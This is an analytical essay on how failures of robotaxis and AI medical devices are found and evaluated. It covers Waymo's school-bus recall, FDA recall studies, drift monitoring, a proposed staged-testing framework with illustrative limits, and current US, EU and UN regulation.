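Companies find some failures in their own records. Others are found because a bystander or a school bus camera recorded them, or because a patient came back ill. A car passing a stopped school bus is immediately recognizable as a failure, while a scan wrongly read as clear can go unnoticed for years. In both fields, showing that a fix worked is harder than finding the failure, because it requires knowing how often the system had the chance to fail.

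### The school bus recall

After a software release dated 20 August 2025, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The cars also have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify the stopped car as being in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and so move it on. The car had detected the bus correctly. The fault came from combining the new prediction method with an old rule, so tests of either part alone might well have missed it.

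Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which a car drove around the front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off. That was the only report NHTSA had on file when it opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

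In October, Waymo's engineers traced the rise in such incidents to the new release. On 30 October, the company decided to issue a fix outside its usual schedule and updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

The Austin school district's lawyer wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said the updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout was still under way. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school travel hours, and Waymo refused. In an email of 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office cited 19 incidents in the city and asked whether a recall would follow (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

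Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so it recorded the fault but required no further repair. The company knew of no collisions and attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The remaining incidents on the district's list may have had other causes, or may not have led to citations.

Early that month the district had also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested for four hours (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). According to the district's head of transport, two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24 violations.

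A session like this can check that the cars recognise each model of bus. But the fault appeared only when the software classified the car as blocking someone, which may seldom happen in a car park without ordinary traffic. The session was also short. By the rule of three, even 100 correct stops in a row would be compatible with failing to stop for 3% of buses.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the incident totals are confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

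### Did the fix work?

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but this doesn't show whether the fix helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before it. Suppose a fleet has 12 incidents in the two months before a fix and 18 in the ten months after it. Then 60% of the incidents happened after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell by 70%, from 6 to 1.8. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that fall would be about 38% to 86%.

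The monthly rate can also mislead, because the cars may have met fewer stopped buses in the later months due to school holidays or a change of routes, or more because the fleet grew. The table continues the invented example with two possible numbers of encounters after the fix.

| | Before the fix | After, few encounters | After, many encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Incidents a month | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
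| Stopped buses met | 1,200 | 1,800 | 12,000 |
| Share of buses passed | 1% | 1% | 0.15% |

With 1,800 encounters the fix did nothing, and with 12,000 it prevented about 85% of the violations that would otherwise have occurred.

In the real case the periods were even more uneven. The faulty release spread about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost 12 months after the fix. That later period had perhaps nine months of school, excluding holidays. If the fix had changed nothing, about 82% of the incidents would have come after it. "A majority" could mean 51%, which would imply that the monthly rate fell by more than three-quarters, or 95%, which would imply that it quadrupled. These figures assume that NHTSA counted incidents evenly across the whole period, but it may not have, since publicity and the agency's questions probably led people to report more of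 them.

The district's counts give a rough idea of the first weeks. It had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, about 13 weeks into the school year, and it recorded five more over about the next five weeks of school, allowing for Thanksgiving and Christmas. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to 1.0, but that difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign of a large improvement by mid-January.

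Waymo's statement about citations is better evidence of a later improvement. At one a week, Austin alone would have produced about 20 violations between the end of March and early November. No citations would be very unlikely unless the cars had improved or the police had stopped issuing them. NHTSA is asking about the November fix, while Waymo is describing its cars as they are now. Both may therefore be right, if the November fix was inadequate and later changes worked better.

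Counting the stopped school buses the cars met before and after each update would settle whether the fixes worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered one, and which software version was running in each incident. With both answers, investigators could calculate the share of stopped buses that cars passed under each version. Waymo would probably count encounters from the cars' own logs, which may leave out any bus the software failed to recognise. Investigators should therefore check a sample of the logs against footage from the buses' cameras.

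They should also sort the incidents by cause. For example, the January violation that followed a remote agent's wrong answer counts against Waymo but doesn't show that the November fix failed.

Comparisons with human drivers also need to account for exposure. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the update made its cars better than people in these situations. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses and records just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, which would be about 3,500 in five months if they were spread evenly over a ten-month school year. Waymo's cars committed 24 in five months, or about 0.7% of that total. That rate is better than human drivers' only if Waymo's cars made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and the public figures don't include that share.

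A company can also deliberately reduce exposure to a hazard while it works on a fix. Another Waymo recall concerned cars that might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA records that Waymo had no finished remedy, so by 20 April 2026 it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Austin's request to keep the cars away during school travel hours would also have reduced exposure. Checking that a car stayed off the road is easier than checking that new software works properly, but the restriction has to remain until the software works.

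### Recalls of medical AI

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA with the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) began within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for comparable devices in general. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

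Those 182 recalls overstate the number of separate faults, because the study counted a recall once for every device it affected and one problem can lead to several recall numbers. A diagnostic or measurement error may also be unrelated to learned behaviour, as with the clock-change bug in IntelePACS.

Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require a maker to test the device prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by the evidence in their FDA summaries and found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for those with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

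A later study found a weaker link. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). Ren et al. conclude that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall, but the interval is also consistent with no effect or a slightly lower chance.

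Even a firm link wouldn't prove that skipping validation causes recalls. A product in a thousand hospitals has many more chances to fail in front of someone than one in three hospitals, and neither the 2.8 nor the type of company accounts fully for how widely hospitals use a device. Suppose makers recall 10% of widely used devices and 2% of rarely used ones, whether or not anyone validated them:

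| | Widely used | Rarely used | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 devices without validation | 400 | 100 | 42 (8.4%) |
| 500 devices with validation | 100 | 400 | 18 (3.6%) |

The unvalidated devices have more than twice the recall rate, although validation makes no difference in this example.

The largest association in the 2025 study may have a similar explanation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch products too early. But public companies may also have more customers to notice faults and larger departments to handle complaints.

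The kind of device could matter too. A scanner that uses AI only to sharpen its images may have no clinical study because it makes no diagnosis, and its maker may recall it for a mechanical fault. The 182 recalls include 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. "No reported validation" means only that the public summary mentions none, and the company may have done tests it didn't publish.

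A more direct approach would be to check whether a clinical study could have caught the fault behind each recall. A study would have a good chance of exposing a model that misses many tumours, but little chance of exposing the clock bug unless it happened to include scans from the right day. Even without the recall figures, hospitals would need validation to know how accurate a device is.

### What incident reports leave out

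Companies that run self-driving cars in the US have to report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order. When a Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But if a car passes a school bus without touching anyone, there may be no crash to report. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of both reportable and non-reportable incidents, but it could do so only after someone else had alerted it to the problem.

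The number of known violations therefore depends on who is watching for them. Austin had cameras on every bus. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district, where Waymo also operates, had no documented violations around its buses. The cars may have committed fewer violations there, or nobody may have recorded them.

In medicine, manufacturers and hospitals report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but the reports often contain too little detail to show whether the AI contributed. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI, and 148 had too little information to tell.

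In the study by Ren and colleagues, devices flagged by a tool that screens for safety problems were about four times as likely to face a recall, though the interval runs from 1.01 to 13.10. Reports of people using a device incorrectly also pointed towards more recalls, but the interval just includes no effect. Both results suggest that complaints can give some warning, but neither identifies a model that has begun to misread scans.

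A doctor can report a missed cancer as an AI failure only if they know that a model read the earlier scan and what answer it gave. But the doctor may see the patient two years later, at another hospital, after the maker has updated the model. A radiologist signed the earlier report, so the miss looks like a human error. The tumour may also have been invisible on the earlier scan, as many interval cancers are.

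Hospitals could make such cases much easier to investigate by storing the model's version, score and alarm threshold with each scan, and recording whether the radiologist saw the model's result before reading the scan. Investigators could then divide each version's misses by the number of scans it processed. A report database alone can't provide that rate because it doesn't record the cases in which nothing went wrong.

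### Monitoring accuracy before the diagnoses arrive

A model can become less accurate even when nobody changes it, because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. This is called performance drift. Hospitals can detect it by comparing the model's answers with the true diagnoses, but in cancer screening some of those aren't known for years, so they have to look for earlier signs.

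Hospitals can monitor the model's inputs, such as patients' ages, scanner settings and image brightness. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, and it often has a simple cause. But some changes don't affect accuracy, and accuracy may fall even when none of the measured inputs has changed. Hospitals can also rerun the model on a fixed set of confirmed cases to check whether a software update has changed its answers. This won't reveal a problem with new patients or a new scanner, because the old cases include neither.

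Another is to count the alarms. Take the screening model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at a hospital that reads 10,000 scans a month, 50 of them from people with cancer:

| | Alarms a month | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal performance | 1,040 | 45 | 5 |
| Specificity falls to 88% | 1,239 | 45 | 5 |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 1,025 | 30 | 20 |

The fall in specificity is obvious within a month. The fall in sensitivity is far more dangerous but removes only 15 alarms, and the monthly total commonly varies by about 30 by chance. A hospital that monitors only its alarm rate would probably not notice that the model was missing four times as many cancers.

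The number of confirmed cancers among the flagged patients is more informative, and biopsies usually provide it within weeks. Here it drops from 45 to 30 a month, which is hard to attribute to chance once it has lasted two or three months. The drop could still have a harmless cause, such as a group of younger patients with fewer cancers.

Radiologists could look for missed cancers by re-reading some of the scans the model didn't flag. A random sample would have to be large, because even at 60% sensitivity, only about one in 450 of those scans would contain a missed cancer. Choosing scans that scored just below the threshold would find more cancers for the same number of readings, but it would miss any in scans with much lower scores.

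As patients fall ill and the missed cancers come to light, the hospital must compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up. Suppose missed cancers appear evenly over the two years after a scan, and a month's scans normally produce five in total. If sensitivity had fallen to 60%, a recent month's scans would eventually produce 20, but only five would have appeared after six months. The hospital should compare those five with the one or two that had appeared six months after an older month's scans. Comparing them with the older month's final total would suggest that nothing had changed.

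Since such small numbers vary a lot by chance, a hospital can add up the excess from month to month:

*New total = previous total + missed cancers seen within six months − allowance (or zero if this is negative)*

With an allowance of three, a normal month usually leaves the total at or near zero, while a month at 60% sensitivity adds two on average. If the hospital investigates when the total passes five, it would typically start after three bad months of scans plus six months of follow-up. By then the model would have missed about 135 more cancers than usual. If radiologists also read every scan and recorded their opinion before seeing the model's, they would catch many of these cancers at the time, and the hospital could spot the problem within weeks from their disagreements with the model.

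## What would a thorough evaluation contain, and how much is required?

A thorough evaluation would start before any testing by listing what could go wrong and setting a limit on how often it may happen, and it would continue for as long as the product was in use. Neither American nor European law requires all of this. US federal law requires very little of it for a robotaxi. Medical regulators require more before a diagnostic tool goes on sale, but they cover tests by informed attackers mostly in non-binding guidance.

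A thorough evaluation could have eight steps, which the two tables work through for imaginary products. The figures are illustrative. No standard sets them, and a regulator could reasonably choose stricter or looser ones. But someone has to write them down before the results are known, because a developer who has seen the results can choose limits that the product meets.

### A robotaxi near schools

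Suppose a company wants to run 100 robotaxis on the streets around schools, including at drop-off and pick-up times.

| Step | Measure | Sample | Result that blocks or suspends release |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards and attackers | Chance that the next incident is of a new kind | 300 past incidents near schools | Above 2% |
| Fix conditions and limits | Planned trips that fit the written conditions | 10,000 trips | Below 99%, or any limit set after testing began |
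| Test the detector | Children detected too late for the car to stop | 3,000 separate crossings | 9 or more |
| Test the whole car | Avoidable collisions with a child-sized dummy | 300 track runs and 30,000 simulated ones | 1 on the track or 21 in simulation |
| Let informed attackers try | Attacks that make the car hit or drive at a person | Two teams for eight weeks | Any attack that works repeatedly |
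| Test the people and the fallback | Remote agents who wrongly say a school bus isn't loading | 1,000 recorded scenes, 50 agents | 5 or more wrong answers |
| Release in stages | Stopped school buses passed illegally | 10,600 encounters | 6 or more |
| Monitor, with rules for stopping | Stopped school buses passed illegally | Every encounter | 3 within 1,000 encounters |

The company can't know what is missing from its list of hazards, but it can estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War:

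*Chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / incidents examined*

If six kinds of incident appear only once among the 300, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 2%. This estimate works for accidents but not for attacks, because attackers can look for something that isn't on the list.

The counts in the table allow for chance. Nine late detections in 3,000 crossings is a rate of 0.3%, but the true rate could still be just over 0.5%, the limit assumed here. Someone must define an "avoidable" collision before the track tests. One option is to count every collision that a car approaching at a careful driver's speed could have avoided. A car that reacted very quickly but approached too fast would then fail, which is the point still in dispute after the Santa Monica collision. The tester should repeat some track runs in the simulator. If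 the simulated car stops where the real one didn't, the 30,000 simulated runs are weak evidence.

The rule of three doesn't work for attackers, because they don't choose attacks at random. But comparing the two teams' results gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second team found two-thirds of the weaknesses the first team found, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of a total of 15. Together the teams found 14, leaving about one. If only 2 were the same, the estimated total would be 60, and 40 would remain. The true number is probably higher, since a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

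The staged release tests whether the car illegally passes more than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses. No violations in 3,000 encounters would be enough, and 100 cars that each met two stopped buses a day would reach that number in 15 school days. But a car with a third of that violation rate would fail this test 63% of the time. Allowing up to five violations in 10,600 encounters gives the same assurance, and that car would pass about 85% of the time, but the test would take 53 school days. A safety driver is on board at first, and any intervention that prevents a violation should count as a violation.

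After a failed trial, the company should have to find the cause and fix it before trying again, and it should report every attempt. A car exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each trial, so ten attempts without any fix would give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

After release, three violations within 1,000 encounters would take the whole fleet off school streets the same day. If a software update made the cars pass 1% of stopped buses, they would reach three violations after about 300 encounters, or a day and a half. About once every two years, the rule would also suspend a fleet whose violation rate was only a third of the limit, which seems acceptable.

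### A chest X-ray triage tool

The second product moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the radiologist's queue. Suppose 1% of the X-rays show an untreated collapsed lung.

| Step | Measure | Sample | Result that blocks or suspends release |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards and attackers | Chance that the next incident is of a new kind | 300 reported delays and misreadings | Above 2% |
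| Fix conditions and limits | X-rays that fit the written conditions | 10,000 in a row at each hospital | Below 95%, or any limit set after testing began |
| Test the detector | Untreated collapsed lungs missed | 400, from five outside hospitals | 50 or more |
| Test in clinical use | Time from X-ray to treatment | 600 patients with a collapsed lung, half with the tool | No clear reduction |
| Let informed attackers try | Altered X-rays that the tool accepts without a warning | 300 altered files, and two teams for eight weeks | 1 or more |
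| Test the people and the fallback | Extra misses by radiologists when the tool raises no alarm | 20 radiologists, 40 cases the tool missed | Over 5 percentage points |
| Release in stages | Collapsed lungs missed while staff can't see the results | 30,000 X-rays, about 300 collapsed lungs | 40 or more |
| Monitor, with rules for stopping | Collapsed lungs that the tool missed and a radiologist found | Every X-ray | 20 in a month |

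The detector test must leave out patients who already have a chest drain, or the tool could pass by recognising the drain rather than the collapsed lung. Finding 400 suitable cases means searching about 40,000 stored X-rays. The limit of 50 misses is a compromise, because by chance a tool that finds 90% of collapsed lungs would fail about 6% of the time and one that finds 85% would pass about 7% of the time.

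Even an accurate tool can do harm, because moving some patients up the queue makes others wait longer. Suppose 40 X-rays are always waiting and a radiologist reads 20 an hour, so everyone waits two hours. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag about 6% of X-rays, and the other patients would wait about seven minutes longer. With a specificity of 60%, it would flag about 40%, and the others, including the one in ten patients with a collapsed lung whom the tool misses, would wait almost three and a half hours.

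This tool is easier to monitor than cancer screening software because a radiologist reads every X-ray within hours. At 10,000 X-rays a month, it should miss about 10 of the 100 collapsed lungs. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, it would miss about 25, which would usually be enough to suspend it within a month. But the count depends on radiologists noticing what the tool missed. If they look less carefully when it raises no alarm, as the readers in the British mammography study seem to have done, the count of misses will be too low.

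### How a safety case joins the results

A safety case turns these results into an argument. Hodge and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way to decide whether an autonomous system is safe enough. The robotaxi company might claim that its cars are acceptably safe on 40 named streets in dry weather. To support this, it would argue that it has found the important hazards, that the cars stop for children and buses, that remote agents answer correctly, that an attacker can't easily cause a collision, and that the company will notice if any of this changes. Each claim needs evidence and a list of its assumptions, for example that simulated children move like real ones.

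Writing the argument out shows how doubts add up. If each of the five supporting claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. Relying on component tests alone is therefore risky. The staged release provides some protection because it tests most of the claims together.

The main objection to safety cases is that a developer can write one to justify a decision it has already made. The engineers who want to release the product choose the claims and the evidence, and they can leave out a hazard without noticing. Something like this happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they already assumed the Nimrod was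 safe.

Outsiders could review the safety case. Hodge and colleagues say that before deployment, independent testers must check the model and the safety case must be approved, and that the case must be maintained afterwards. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser for approving work it hadn't properly checked. A reviewer needs to see the failed tests, be able to refuse approval, and be paid the same whether or not it approves the case.

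The developer can also state in advance what evidence would defeat each claim. If Waymo had committed to a stopping rule before release, the company and the Austin school district could have settled whether the cars should stay away during school travel hours just by counting violations. This protection seems stronger than review alone, because a developer can't easily explain away a result that it said would change its mind, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody listed.

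### What the rules require of a robotaxi

Most standards that describe such an evaluation for vehicles are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them. ISO 21448 explains how to look for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components and the data used to train them. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass marks.

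UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, is binding in countries that apply it. In the EU, it has covered new cars generally since July 2024. A car maker must assess and test its vehicles against a list of threats that includes false satellite signals. The regulation doesn't prescribe a test for mirrors or altered signs. Makers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they comply.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. Countries that apply the rules under a 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the same rules to a 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition of approvals and leaves each country to change its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*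 (2026), written while the rules were still a draft, says the US "almost certainly" won't copy them into its regulations.

The draft that Sidley describes covers most of the eight steps. Makers would have to define the operating conditions, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, undergo audits and monitor their cars after release. But the draft has no numerical limits. For example, it requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no amount of testing could establish. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, acknowledged that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

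That leaves a lot to the judgment of the officials who read the safety cases. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), guidance to help them was still a draft in the spring, with a review due in September. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but treats them as a beginning, not as proof that the technology works.

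In the United States, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate if it has doubts. None of the standards now in force tests whether a driverless car can detect a child or a stopped school bus. Some states add their own requirements. California, for instance, requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public.

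Tesla's Cybercab shows how little self-certification covers. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of these cars into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla told the agency that they meet every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply. The notice doesn't mention hazard detection, so even if NHTSA finds that Tesla certified the cars correctly, we would still know almost nothing about whether they detect pedestrians.

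Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla and the administration both want to remove outdated rules and may disagree only about the pace. NHTSA is working on eight rule changes but says that existing standards apply until it finishes. One change would drop the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with no manual controls. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the agency would keep the required stopping distances but measure them from when the driving software sends the braking command. At 30 mph, a car that took two seconds to notice a child would travel 27 metres before the measurement began and still pass.

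NHTSA plans to test how well vehicles drive. According to an agenda entry from the Office of Management and Budget, the agency expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and assess them with objective, repeatable tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. That is fair to manufacturers, but a company can tune its cars to a test it knows in advance. The agency could publish the skills and limits and keep the exact scenarios secret.

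In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have required independent assessments of participating companies' safety cases. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Crowell & Moring report that industry groups objected to the reporting burden and that the agency expected few companies to join. The National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be mandatory.

The SELF DRIVE bill would require a safety case for every automated driving system, but Smart Cities Dive reports that manufacturers could certify their own, which is what critics of safety cases worry about. The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*).

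### What the rules require of a triage tool

US law requires evidence before the X-ray tool can be sold. A federal regulation on radiology triage software calls for performance tests planned in advance, with enough cases from important patient groups to estimate how well the tool works in each. These tests cover much of the detector test, although the regulation sets no single pass mark. A randomised trial in clinical use is usually optional.

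Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) distinguishes between cybersecurity law and the FDA's advice on how to follow it. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and to list their software components. The FDA (2026) updated its guidance in February, but the recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes. A maker could therefore comply with the law without having anyone attack the model itself to test it.

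The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which includes monitoring after release, has been a draft since January 2025. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, said in April 2026 that a final version was planned. But the FDA has put it on its "B-list" of guidance it will publish if resources permit.

Planned changes to a model have clearer rules. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a maker can submit a plan for future updates and then make them without a new application each time. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance on what to include as nonbinding, but a maker that uses an authorised plan must follow it. The X-ray tool's plan could include repeating the 400-case test for every new version, which would make the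 company's voluntary commitment binding.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires risk management, clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. Most diagnostic software also needs approval from an independent body. The AI Act adds duties on training data, human oversight and resistance to attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. These would be the most direct legal requirements for the fifth step, but they don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which included medical devices under the original Act.

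| Step | Robotaxi, US federal law | Robotaxi, UN rules where they apply | X-ray tool, US | X-ray tool, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards and attackers | Advisory | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Fix conditions and limits | Absent | Binding for conditions, no numerical limits | Binding for intended use and test plan | Binding for intended use |
| Test the detector | Absent | Binding, no pass mark | Binding, no single pass mark | Binding, no single pass mark |
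| Test the whole system or clinical use | Absent | Binding, no pass mark | Trial usually optional | Depends on existing evidence |
| Let informed attackers try | Advisory | Binding for security tests in general | Advisory | Advisory until the AI Act duties apply |
| Test the people and the fallback | Absent | Binding in general terms | Mostly advisory | Binding in general terms |
| Release in stages | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
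| Monitor, with rules for stopping | Binding for crash reports only | Binding, no preset stopping rule | Binding for injury and malfunction reports | Binding, no preset stopping rule |

### The cost of testing and the cost of delay

A small company may struggle to pay for stricter testing, such as thousands of staged crossings or a randomised trial. Delay can also lead to more deaths if the system is safer than the people it would replace. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation gives fewer road deaths as a reason to speed up deployment and promises the first federal standards for automated driving competency. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who profit from crashes for keeping safer cars off the road. Brooks (2026), an industry critic testifying for the Center for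 Auto Safety, told Congress that more than 100 people a day die on American roads, but also expressed "grave concerns" about the SELF DRIVE bill.

The harm a delay causes depends on what is delayed. At the rates in Waymo's running tally, keeping a fleet that drives two million miles a week off the road for a year would lead to about 21 more crashes with serious or worse injuries. If the school bus trial kept another 2,900 cars from driving 10 miles each school day near schools, human drivers would cover about 1.5 million miles instead, with about 0.3 more such crashes. A narrow trial is therefore worth running even if the company is fairly confident that it will pass, while a general ban needs much stronger reasons.

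These figures apply only to a company whose cars are already much safer than human drivers. Nobody knows whether a new company's cars are that safe until someone tests them. If they were twice as dangerous as human drivers, a year of driving on the same scale would cause about 22 extra crashes of this kind. A faulty update can also reach every car in a fleet within days, while a bad human driver affects only one car.

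In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving car makers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a new standard for automatic emergency braking, including pedestrian detection. This technology is simpler than self-driving, but *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Morrison as saying that it has progressed less than expected and that the extra time will ensure thorough testing. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, and found it hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The two policies could be consistent if robotaxis brake more reliably than ordinary new cars, and a federal test of robotaxis' hazard detection would be the obvious way to find out.

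In medicine, delaying a tool's use can harm patients. During the X-ray tool's three-month silent test, about 270 patients with a collapsed lung would wait two hours for a reading that the tool could have moved to the front of the queue, and some might get worse in that time. Pooling cases from several hospitals would shorten the test, but each hospital would then have fewer cases and might not notice if the tool works badly on its scanners.
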